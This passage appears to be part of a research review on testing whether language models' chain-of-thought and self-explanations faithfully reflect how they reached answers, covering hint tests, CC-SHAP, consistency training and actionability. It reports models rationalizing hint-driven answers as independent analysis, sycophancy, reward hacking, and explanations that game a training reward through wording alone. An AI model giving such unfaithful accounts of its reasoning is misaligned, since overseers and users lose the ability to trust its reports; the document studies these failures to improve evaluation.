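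This method evaluates the reasoning as the model wrote it, so the result doesn't depend on how the model reacts to altered text, as it does when a test truncates the reasoning or adds a mistake. The two parts of the distance may also help distinguish kinds of failure. Reasoning that the annotators considered a rationalization of an answer already chosen correlated more strongly with mismatched descriptions (0.58) than with mismatched links (0.22). For chains whose steps didn't really depend on one another, the correlation was 0.24 with mismatched descriptions and 0.61 with mismatched links.

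But Shen and colleagues trained the compression network on the human labels, so that the distance would be small for chains labeled faithful and large for the others. The distance therefore does not directly measure how far the text departs from the computation. The annotators applied criteria to what they could observe, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection. The 78 percent accuracy shows that the method can predict the annotators' labels, which may not match what happened inside the model. Training on labels also gives the method an advantage over the editing tests, which apply a fixed rule.

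Some of what the detector learned seems specific to the subject matter. A detector trained on the biomedical questions did about as well on LogicQA as one trained on LogicQA itself, but in most cases where a detector was trained on the algebra problems and tested on another dataset, or the reverse, the F1 score fell by more than half. The published comparisons also don't include a detector trained only on the layer-15 activations, which would show how much the circuits add.

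This method does not extract concepts, so the distance does not directly penalize an omitted cause. The tracing may even exclude the cause from the start. To keep the circuits small, Shen and colleagues trace contributions only from the selected words within each sentence of the reasoning. In the planet example, the expert's sentence is part of the question, so it would not appear in any circuit as a source. The circuits also cover only how the model wrote its reasoning. If the model wrote a paragraph about the orbit of Venus and then picked (A) because of the expert, the circuits would not include the decisive step.

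## The case for judging explanations by usefulness or consistency instead

A test that examines a model's activations can miss the decisive cause, and a false account can pass a test that compares outputs. In response, one 2026 position paper argues that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people act. Another argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, the property that Parcalabescu and Frank said researchers were mistaking for faithfulness.

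### Explanations that help people act

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to evaluate self-explanations for *actionability*, meaning how well the explanations help people make informed decisions and take effective action. The term comes from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes it as a standard for all research that tries to explain neural networks. For example, a list of the activations that led a model to reject a loan could be perfectly faithful but useless to the applicant.

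Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". In the imaginary loan example, the model's explanation left out the applicant's neighborhood, so an applicant who trusts it and spends a year paying on time may still be rejected again. On this account, someone has to establish that an explanation is faithful before anyone relies on it, so judging explanations by actionability still requires a way to measure faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues also consider existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for self-explanations, and they offer guidelines for better tests but no new test.

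How much faithfulness matters depends on how people use the explanation. In one proposed use, a model gives a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's record, so how the model arrived at it makes little difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that people should treat such explanations as arguments to evaluate, so their warning about unfaithful explanations seems too strong here. In another use, regulators or affected people rely on explanations to audit or contest an automated decision. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's neighborhood influenced a rejection needs to know how the model reached its decision, and a good argument for the rejection doesn't show that.

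A third use is to have a model restate another explanation method's results in plain language. Researchers can then compare the text with those results, which is easier than comparing it with the model's whole computation. But the text can only be as faithful as that method.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring actionability with experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, including their accuracy and how long they take. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, would do well in such an experiment without being faithful.

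### Consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it is time to optimize language models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect faults that appear only when someone compares two answers. For example, the model's choice of Venus looks like a simple mistake until someone compares it with the answer the model gives without the expert's sentence in the prompt.

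The proposal rests on a *consistency function*, φ, which gives higher values to sets of inputs and outputs that fit together. In its simplest form, for two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ with outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, it is

φ = **1**[*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) → *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − 1

*R* is a relation between the inputs, and *S* is the relation that the outputs should have if *R* holds. The bracket is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it doesn't, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. In the planet example, *R* could be "these are the same question, except that one includes an expert's opinion", and *S* could be "the answers are the same". A model that answers (B) without the expert's opinion and (A) with it gets −1. If 30 out of 100 such pairs are inconsistent, the average is −0.3.

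One way to train for consistency is to maximize

(ordinary training objective) + λ × (average φ)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective is necessary because φ doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A model that answers (A) both times gets the maximum of 0, and so does one that gives the same vague reply to everything. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the function by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

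Explanations belong to what the paper calls the *meta-level*, where one output describes the model's behavior on other inputs and φ compares the two. Suppose a model says that the expert had no influence, but its answer changes when the experimenter deletes the expert's sentence. Training could remove this inconsistency by teaching the model either to admit the influence or to ignore the expert. Pres and colleagues want to use both methods, which they call self-description and self-alignment. Ignoring the expert may well be the better result, but it makes the explanation true by changing the model, and the explanation was still false of the model that first gave it.

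Pres and colleagues treat the faithfulness of a chain of thought as one kind of self-consistency. They therefore largely agree with Parcalabescu and Frank about what behavioral tests measure, but they consider self-consistency worth improving for its own sake. They concede that consistency of behavior and explanations "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", but they expect deception to become harder for a model to sustain as the range of consistency checks grows.

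### Predicting the result of a patch

In one of the paper's case studies, the model has to describe how it responds to activation patching. A researcher patches an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and records whether the answer changes from "France" to "Italy". φ is 0 if the model's statement about the patch explains the change in the output, and −1 if it doesn't.

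This case study uses an experiment from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025). They divided the layers of Qwen3-8B into four blocks and patched one block at a time. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether each patch would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The copy received the prompt, the location of the patch and the inserted activation. In a second task, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained the copy to predict how removing the hint would affect the answer. The table shows how often each model's predictions were exactly right.

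| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Requiring an explanation to be consistent with the results of patching is a stricter test than requiring consistency between texts, because even models with identical outputs may respond differently to a patch. If a model says that it added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1, its explanation implies that it represents the carry internally and that removing the carry would change the answer from 95 to 85. A researcher who can change activations can check this, which provides more ways to detect a false explanation.

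Even so, correctly predicting the effects of patches doesn't show that a model can explain its ordinary answers. The trained copy answered questions about specified patches, which is different from saying why it chose Venus. It also received the inserted activation, so it could have recognized Rome there and inferred that the answer would be Italy. That requires familiarity with how Qwen represents cities, so Llama would have been at a disadvantage.

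Another result supports this explanation. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe which inputs activate particular features in Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A closely related model can apparently describe a model's features as well as the model itself can. The researchers also find that explanations improve as the explaining model's activations become more like those of the model it describes.

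Li and colleagues also trained only a copy of the model being explained and kept the original fixed. The copy therefore describes its earlier version, which they acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They advise checking such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Rewarding explanations for mentioning influences

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* trains models on outputs alone. It explicitly uses "observable influence as a proxy for internal computation" because the researchers have no access to the computations that correspond to a self-explanation.

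In their example, a model says Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful. When the experimenters insert "secretly", the model says Jordan did it to take credit. The new explanation should mention "secretly", as in the counterfactual test.

The experimenters record influence *I* as 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and mention *M* as 1 if the explanation cites the insertion. The reward is

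*r* = **1**{*M* ⇔ *I*}

An explanation earns 1 for mentioning an insertion that changed the answer or for leaving out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The training data contains equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so a model that always mentions them, or never does, earns an average of 0.5.

The experimenters trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions with either random words or opinions inserted, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". They then tested each version on new questions with the same type of insertion, using Phi-CCT to measure the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. With random words, the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.21 to 0.40 for Qwen. With opinions, it rose from about 0.05 to above 0.6 for both models.

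### Truer explanations or better scores

The paper's examples show that an explanation can earn the reward without becoming truer. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and Llama has to say what Remy will want to do next. Llama first chose "give directions in an organized fashion". When the experimenters inserted "tutorially" into that option, it switched to making sure that the directions were accurate. After training on random words, its explanation was that Remy would not worry about "making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer and leaves out the inserted word's effect on it, but it earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

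In another example, the experimenters inserted "smilingly" into a sentence about a fashion model at a photo shoot, and Qwen's answer changed from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen's explanation was that the other sentence didn't mention smiling. It earned no reward because the scoring didn't count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen gave essentially the same reason but used the word "smilingly", and earned the reward. These are single cases and don't show how much of the overall gain came from such changes in wording.

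The gains on opinions could also come from a simpler rule, which is to mention the teacher whenever the model's answer matches the teacher's. This rule could score well because the inserted opinions always favored a wrong answer, so a model that agreed with the teacher had probably been influenced by the teacher. Anyone could apply it after reading the question and the answer. The explanations would be right about the teacher more often, which would help a user who worries about that kind of influence, but they wouldn't draw on the process that produced the answer or reveal other kinds of influence. The experimenters looked for explanations that copied the prompt or became shorter, but neither check would detect this rule.

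The experimenters measured influence before training and didn't update the labels as the model changed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* acknowledges that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels.

Consistency training can reinforce whatever is already consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods tended to reduce reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increase sycophancy (such as agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic). The researchers hypothesize that consistency training weakens misbehavior that varies with the prompt and strengthens misbehavior that is stable. They didn't train explanations, and much of the effect may have come from training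 models on their own outputs. Still, a model would explain one sum after another by saying "I carried the 1", so consistency training might reinforce that explanation too.

Some of these methods generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misbehavior if higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. The same mathematics applies to false explanations. Suppose half of a model's explanations pass a consistency test, and 30 percent of those that pass are false, compared with 60 percent of those that fail, so 45 percent are false overall. If the model writes four explanations and keeps one that passes whenever it can, the proportion falls to about 32 percent. But if 60 percent of those that pass are false, compared with 30 percent of those that fail, the proportion rises from 45 to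 about 58 percent. Training on a consistency score therefore makes explanations truer only if the more consistent ones already tend to be true.

A model that had learned to identify the causes of its answers should also be able to report kinds of influence that were absent from its training. After training on random words, Llama and Qwen scored only 0.06 and 0.07 on opinions, about the same as before training. After training on opinions, Llama improved from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words, but Qwen didn't improve. (The paper's text attributes the 0.18 to training on random words, but its results table attributes it to training on opinions.) Models trained on opinions did better with opinions in new datasets, where Qwen reached 0.69 and Llama 0.25. Most of what the models learned therefore seems specific to one type of insertion.

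Researchers could also check for self-knowledge, as in the NSG experiments, by having a second model trained with the same rewards explain the first model's answers.

Evidence from inside the model could help answer the question of grounding. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to choose products for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, then asked them to state those preferences. They compared 32 pairs of models in which both made good choices but only one reported the preferences accurately. For each model, they calculated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, as one would expect if accurate reports draw on the same information as the choices.

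This experiment compared accurate reports with inaccurate ones, and behavioral tests can already distinguish the two in this setting. It is harder to detect when a model describes its influences correctly only by following an outside rule, such as mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. To show that an internal measure can detect this, researchers would have to compare such a model with one whose reports are equally accurate but grounded.

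## Whether an inconsistent explanation must be unfaithful

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that a faithful explanation must be consistent. Researchers who use the tests assume something similar whenever they report a failed test as unfaithfulness. The claim is plausible if consistency means agreement with what the explanation implies. If a model writes that an expert had no influence on it, but its answers reliably change when the expert's statement is removed from the prompt, the explanation is false. But a test compares the results with what the experimenter expects, which may be something the explanation never implied.

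### How a faithful explanation can fail

An edit can change a model's answer indirectly. Suppose a model judges the review "The acting is superb but the plot drags" to be positive. When an experimenter inserts "really" before "drags", the model switches to negative and explains that the plot drags. If the new word made the model give more weight to the plot, the explanation is correct, but it fails the counterfactual test because it doesn't contain "really".

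Atanasova and colleagues defend the requirement by citing research on counterfactual explanations, which explains an answer by the edit that changes it. That makes sense if the question is why the answer changed. But in its second run, the model was asked to explain why the edited review was negative, and it saw only that review, so it had no way of knowing there had been another version.

A decision can also have two sufficient causes. Suppose a bank's model rejects every applicant who has a low income or has missed payments. One applicant has both problems, and the model explains that it rejected her because of her low income and missed payments. An experimenter then edits her application:

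| Income | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Reject |
| Normal | Yes | Reject |
| Low | No | Reject |
| Normal | No | Approve |

If two facts in an application are each sufficient for the model's decision, changing either one alone makes no difference. A test that changes one fact at a time would therefore show no effect from either, and the model would appear to have invented both reasons in its explanation. Changing both facts together reveals their effect, but an application with 20 facts has 190 possible pairs, and if three facts were each sufficient, changing any two would not alter the decision.

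A different model that checked payments first, and looked at income only when the payment record was clean, would produce the same table. In that model, the applicant's income would play no part in the rejection, so citing it would be a mistake. These four decisions can't show which model the bank has.

Blocking one cause inside the model can have the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes evidence that when researchers block one route to an answer, another can take over. In its example, a model asked for √144 still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, because it can also recall the answer or calculate it another way. The paper counts this against the step, since it requires each step to be causally relevant and considers a step irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. By that rule, both reasons for rejecting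 the loan are irrelevant, although together they are the whole basis for the decision. The rule is therefore too strict for decisions with several sufficient causes.

Chance can produce failures too. If a model answers (A) 60 percent of the time and (B) 40 percent, two runs on the same question will disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An experimenter who runs the model once before an edit and once after it could mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the edit. Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times on 100 ComVE examples with seven models, and the scores varied considerably for every test except CC-SHAP. Comparing probabilities, or many runs of each version of the question, largely solves this problem.

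Editing a chain of thought may also produce text unlike any the model would write. The answer may then change because the text is strange, even if the edited step didn't matter. Reasoning that the model had used would then fail the paraphrase test. In the truncation and added-mistake tests, a changed answer counts as a pass, so strange text could let reasoning pass that the model had ignored. Truncation can still fail a faithful chain if the model, left without its reasoning, happens to guess the same answer.

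### Do language models break the three assumptions?

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a more general case against tests that edit inputs. They argue that nondeterminism undermines the model assumption, prompt sensitivity undermines the prediction assumption, and stored knowledge undermines the linearity assumption.

The nondeterminism argument is that one model can give different answers to the same input, so it is hard to say when two models make the same predictions. But most of this randomness enters when the program picks a word from the model's probabilities. The same calculation can lead to (A) in one run and (B) in the next, so the model assumption can be restated in terms of those probabilities. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that models that perform similarly can produce substantially different explanations. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because two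 models can be equally accurate without giving the same answers. The networks that learned to add by angles or by midpoints are a better counterexample.

Prompt sensitivity is a more serious problem. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so two inputs that look almost identical to a person may not be similar for the model. When inserting an adjective changes an answer, the adjective's meaning may be irrelevant, and any extra word in that position might have had the same effect. In that case, a faithful explanation need not mention the adjective. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens by making neutral edits, such as adding a space. If neutral edits change 15 answers out of 100 and adjectives change 20, most of those 20 changes probably have little to do with what the adjectives mean.

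Stored knowledge matters because a model may ignore the text it is supposed to classify. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can still predict a review's sentiment without any of the words that express it. They consider this a reason to distrust tests that remove words, but they also concede that if an explanation cites those words and the prediction survives without them, the explanation is unfaithful and the test has worked. This concession may go too far, since the model could have used the words when they were present and relied on stored knowledge when they were missing. That would be another case of two sufficient causes, which violates the linearity assumption that each part of the input contributes independently.

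These arguments are good reasons to repeat runs, add neutral edits and change several things at once. They don't show that edits are uninformative.

### Deciding what counts as a mention

Even if an edit works as intended, someone has to decide whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same reasoning traces. Twelve models with publicly available weights, ranging from 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The methods then classified its reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint:

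- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", classified 74.4 percent of the traces as faithful.
- The same search, with three language models voting on the traces it didn't match, classified 82.6 percent as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7 percent as faithful.

The share of unfaithful traces was therefore 17.4 percent by the second method and 30.3 percent by the third. The difference depended heavily on the type of hint:

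| Type of hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 |

A sycophancy hint presents the answer as someone's opinion. For these hints, the search and vote classified 883 traces as faithful that Claude classified as unfaithful, and the reverse happened for only 2. In a typical disagreement, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The search finds the mention of the professor, but Claude classifies the trace as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason.

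The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the search and vote and seventh by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Young also notes that an earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 and 74.8 percent by these two methods. The earlier study used different prompts and another version of the model, so the classification methods account for only part of that gap.

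Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's stricter reading seems better for detecting hidden influence, because every trace comes from a case where the model switched to the hinted answer. A model that then claims to have reached B independently is probably giving a misleading account, even if it mentions the professor. But the study has no human labels, so we can't tell how often Claude applied its own standard correctly.

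### Faithful without mentioning the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint given with the question. They added hints to questions from three datasets and tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata, or black squares that marked an option. In about 80 percent or more of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint.

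The researchers used a language model to detect acknowledgments, and its individual verdicts were poor. In a check on 100 traces, its precision was 36 percent, its recall 31 percent and its accuracy 80 percent. These figures imply that people found about 16 acknowledgments and the model about 14, but they agreed on only 5. The overall rate could therefore be roughly right even though most of the model's positive verdicts were wrong. The researchers repeated their first analysis on traces that contained none of the hint's words and found a similar pattern.

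In that analysis, the researchers ran other tests on the traces that had failed. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in about 60 percent for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. In other settings it almost never did. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B with metadata hints, the answer changed in 1 of 471 cases on one dataset. The researchers also trained the smaller models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could evaluate contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

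These results are evidence that the models sometimes relied on reasoning that didn't mention the hint, but not that the reasoning described the decision accurately. The earlier paragraph about the orbit of Venus would also pass the test because it decided the answer, even though the expert's sentence prompted it.

Zaman and Srivastava next asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* responses that followed the hint. If each response mentions the hint with probability *p*, that chance is

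1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With the professor's hint, it came close to 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50 percent for the other two small models. With the metadata and black squares, it hardly rose. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness: the model had to compress its reasoning and left the hint out.

The formula allows a less favorable reading. A model that mentions the hint in one of ten responses has an 81 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen, but nine in ten users would see an explanation without it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if the mentions were random, the curves should rise similarly for every type of hint. But if only one response in a thousand mentions the metadata, the chance at *k* = 16 is still under 2 percent, so random mentions at different base rates could also produce the observed curves. The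 experiment also collected more responses, not longer ones, so it doesn't test whether compression caused the omissions.

Their third experiment separated two effects of the hint on the answer. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when the experimenter leaves out the hint but supplies the reasoning the model wrote with it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer, (A), is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.55 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.45.

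With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. This is the best evidence in the paper that reasoning can still affect the answer when it omits the hint. As in the film review case, the hint changed the reasoning, and the reasoning changed the answer.

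### Whether the omission misleads anyway

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* grants that tests based on mentioning a hint may overstate unfaithfulness, but it requires a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause. That requirement supports a strong reply to Zaman and Srivastava. If an explanation discusses the orbit of Venus and doesn't mention the expert, a reader will assume that the model would have chosen Venus without the expert's opinion. That assumption is wrong whether the opinion affected the answer directly or through the explanation, so the explanation is misleading in either case.

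The reply works for decisive causes, which auditors most need to know about, but it doesn't cover every omission. According to the paper itself, a chain of thought need not describe every internal computation. The paper calls rationalizing a hinted answer "actively misleading", but describes reasoning that leaves out a shortcut as "lossy, not false".

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more formal version of completeness. For a prompt *P*, a chain of thought *C* and an answer *A*, they call the chain complete if

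*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

which means that the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer to someone who already has the chain. They distinguish this from sufficiency, where the chain is enough to predict the answer, and necessity, where changing the chain changes the answer. A chain can be necessary and still omit information that matters, which fits many of Zaman and Srivastava's cases.

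Jia and colleagues use an unmentioned hint as their main example of incompleteness, but their formula doesn't always classify a chain that omits the hint as incomplete. If the expert's opinion affects the answer only through the paragraph about Venus, the prompt adds no information about the answer once the paragraph is known, so the chain is complete. It can still fail the disclosure requirement in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* because it doesn't mention the expert.

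### What a failed test licenses

A failed test is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness but not proof, and the evidence is weaker the more often faithful explanations also fail. In the earlier example, all 50 faithful explanations passed and 20 of the 50 unfaithful ones failed. If 10 of the faithful ones had also failed, only 20 of the 30 failed explanations (67 percent) would have been unfaithful. The test's overall failure rate isn't enough to calculate this share.

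Researchers can often draw a narrower conclusion with more confidence. A failed truncation test, for example, shows that the model didn't need the missing text. When a chain of thought gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then uses the correct value of 13 without comment, a reader can see without running a test that the written steps don't account for the answer.

A failed hint test supports a stronger conclusion if the hint changes the answer across repeated runs, neutral edits don't have the same effect, and a careful reader finds no acknowledgment of the hint in the explanation. For the planet question, such a result would establish that the explanation left out a decisive influence, but not that Venus's nearness to the Sun played no part in the answer.

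## Whether the tests agree with one another

Tests that measure the same property should usually give similar results for the same models and questions. Parcalabescu and Frank were the first to check this, running the existing tests and their own measure, CC-SHAP, on a common set of models and tasks. The tests disagreed, and this disagreement is the main experimental support for their argument. The scores themselves are now of historical interest because the models were released in 2023 or earlier.

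### How CC-SHAP works

CC-SHAP compares how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The method has four steps.

**Shapley values.** The experimenter hides different combinations of input tokens and records the probability that the model gives to a particular output. A token's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when the token becomes visible, weighted so that every order of revealing the tokens counts equally:

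φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × (*val*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *val*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other tokens, *N* is the number of tokens, and *val*(*S*) is the probability of the output when only the tokens in *S* are visible.

Suppose the planet prompt has two parts, the expert's sentence and the question. The model gives (A) a probability of 0.30 when it sees neither, 0.40 with only the question, 0.60 with only the expert's sentence, and 0.90 with both. Revealing the expert's sentence adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.40. The question adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.90.

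An input of 30 tokens has over a billion combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore estimate the values from a random sample of 2*N* + 1 combinations, which is 61 for 30 tokens. Even so, CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example.

A contribution ratio is a Shapley value divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the Shapley values. The expert's sentence gets 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and the question gets 0.33. A token that lowered the probability gets a negative ratio.

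CC-SHAP averages the ratios across all the output tokens in an explanation, since each token has its own set. If an input has three tokens and an explanation has two, with ratios of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.0, 0.4, 0.6), the input tokens' contributions to the explanation are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

**Comparison.** The score is the cosine similarity of the answer's contributions *a* and the explanation's contributions *e*:

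CC-SHAP = Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² × √Σ *e*ⱼ²)

Suppose the answer's contributions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With the explanation above, the numerator is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21 and the denominator is 0.46, so the score is 0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46. An explanation with contributions of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would score about 0.98.

A score of 1 means that the contributions are in the same proportions, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. A moderately positive score doesn't show that the answer and the explanation depended most on the same token. The explanation that scored 0.46 completely reverses the order of importance, but its score is well above zero because all the contributions are positive.

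Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, addressed this by comparing the order of the contributions instead of their size. Their measure, Spearman rank correlation, gives −1 and 1 in the two examples. They generated five explanations for each of thousands of commonsense questions and compared the best with the worst. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation differed clearly between the best and worst explanations (0.32 and 0.05), while the average cosine score barely differed (0.087 and 0.077).

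### Same tokens, different processes

Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP a step closer to the model's inner workings because it shows which input tokens an output depends on, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency. CC-SHAP is calculated entirely from the probabilities of outputs given visible parts of the input, so it uses more detailed outputs than the other tests but never examines activations. It also depends on how the model reacts when tokens are hidden, although it doesn't require specially written edits.

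CC-SHAP therefore can't distinguish two algorithms that rely on the same tokens to the same extent. For example, a model could add 36 and 59 by carrying a 1 or by combining a rough estimate with a final digit, and both methods require all four digits. Because CC-SHAP doesn't check what an explanation claims, an explanation that describes carrying can score highly whichever method the model used, as long as it also depends on those digits.

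CC-SHAP can also give a faithful explanation a low score. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute to it much as they contributed to the answer. But writing an explanation is a different task from choosing an answer. Suppose the expert's sentence accounts for 0.6 of the model's choice of Venus, and the model writes, "I chose Venus because an expert had recommended that answer." The expert's sentence might contribute 0.9 to the words "expert" and "recommended" but only 0.1 to each of the other eight words. Its average contribution is then 0.26, less than half its contribution to the answer, even though the explanation gives the right reason. If the rest of the prompt counts as a single token, the CC-SHAP score is about 0.80.

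Models that process images may provide a real example. *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2025) found that the image contributed more to explanations than to answers in all four models it tested. The difference was larger for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. One would expect a difference even if the explanations were accurate, though it could also mean that they misrepresent how the models answered. For example, a model that says the paint on a street is yellow, and then explains that there is construction, has to use more of the picture for the explanation.

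### Seven tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank's Comparative Consistency Bank contains results for GPT-2, released in 2019, and ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, five of them base models and five chat models. Each model answered 100 questions from each of five tasks, including ComVE and sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset.

The paper says it implements eight existing tests but names only seven: counterfactual edits, rebuilt inputs, biasing features, truncation, added mistakes, filler and paraphrasing. Counting CC-SHAP would make eight, but it was a new test, not an existing one. The paper reports results for the rebuilt-inputs test only on ComVE, so the other four tasks each have results from six existing tests.

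The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples that four of the models passed.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | 65 | 60 | 12 | 58 |
| Biasing feature | 1 | 47 | 1 | 100 |
| Truncation | 53 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Added mistake | 58 | 26 | 5 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 47 | 59 | 99 | 100 |

On one test, 65 percent of Llama 2 7B's post-hoc explanations counted as faithful, while on another, only 1 percent of its chains of thought did. The tests were applied to different kinds of explanation, so this gap doesn't show that they disagree. Tests can also differ in strictness and still agree about which explanations are better, just as a hard exam and an easy one can rank students in the same order.

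GPT-2 scored 0 on some tests and 100 on others because its final answer almost never changed, whatever the experimenters did to its reasoning. An unchanged answer passes the biasing and paraphrase tests but fails the truncation, added-mistake and filler tests. Only the counterfactual test gave GPT-2 intermediate scores, between 35 and 91 percent across the five tasks. In this version of the test, an explanation also passes if no insertion changes the answer, so a model can score well by ignoring the insertions.

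Truncation and paraphrasing also rank the 11 models in nearly opposite orders on e-SNLI, where their published scores have a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation is negative on all five tasks, and the weakest is −0.47. Differences in strictness can't explain the negative correlations. The likely reason is that both tests mainly detect how easily a change to the reasoning changes the answer, but they score a changed answer in opposite ways.

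### Models that were close to guessing

Many of the models could barely do the tasks. Guessing gets about 33 percent of the e-SNLI questions right, and the models got between 21 and 54 percent when they answered directly. Three chat models did much better than chance on ComVE, where guessing gets 50 percent, but not when they wrote a chain of thought first. Llama 2 13B Chat fell from 94 to 48 percent and Mistral 7B Instruct from 94 to 62 percent. The tests of reasoning therefore mostly examined models that scored little better than chance when they reasoned first. When a model gives two options nearly equal probability, almost any edit can change its answer, so the change is weak evidence of what the reasoning contributed.

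The samples were also small. With 100 questions, a pass rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction. The gap between 1 and 65 percent is too large for sampling error to explain, but Llama 2 7B's scores of 53, 57 and 58 are indistinguishable.

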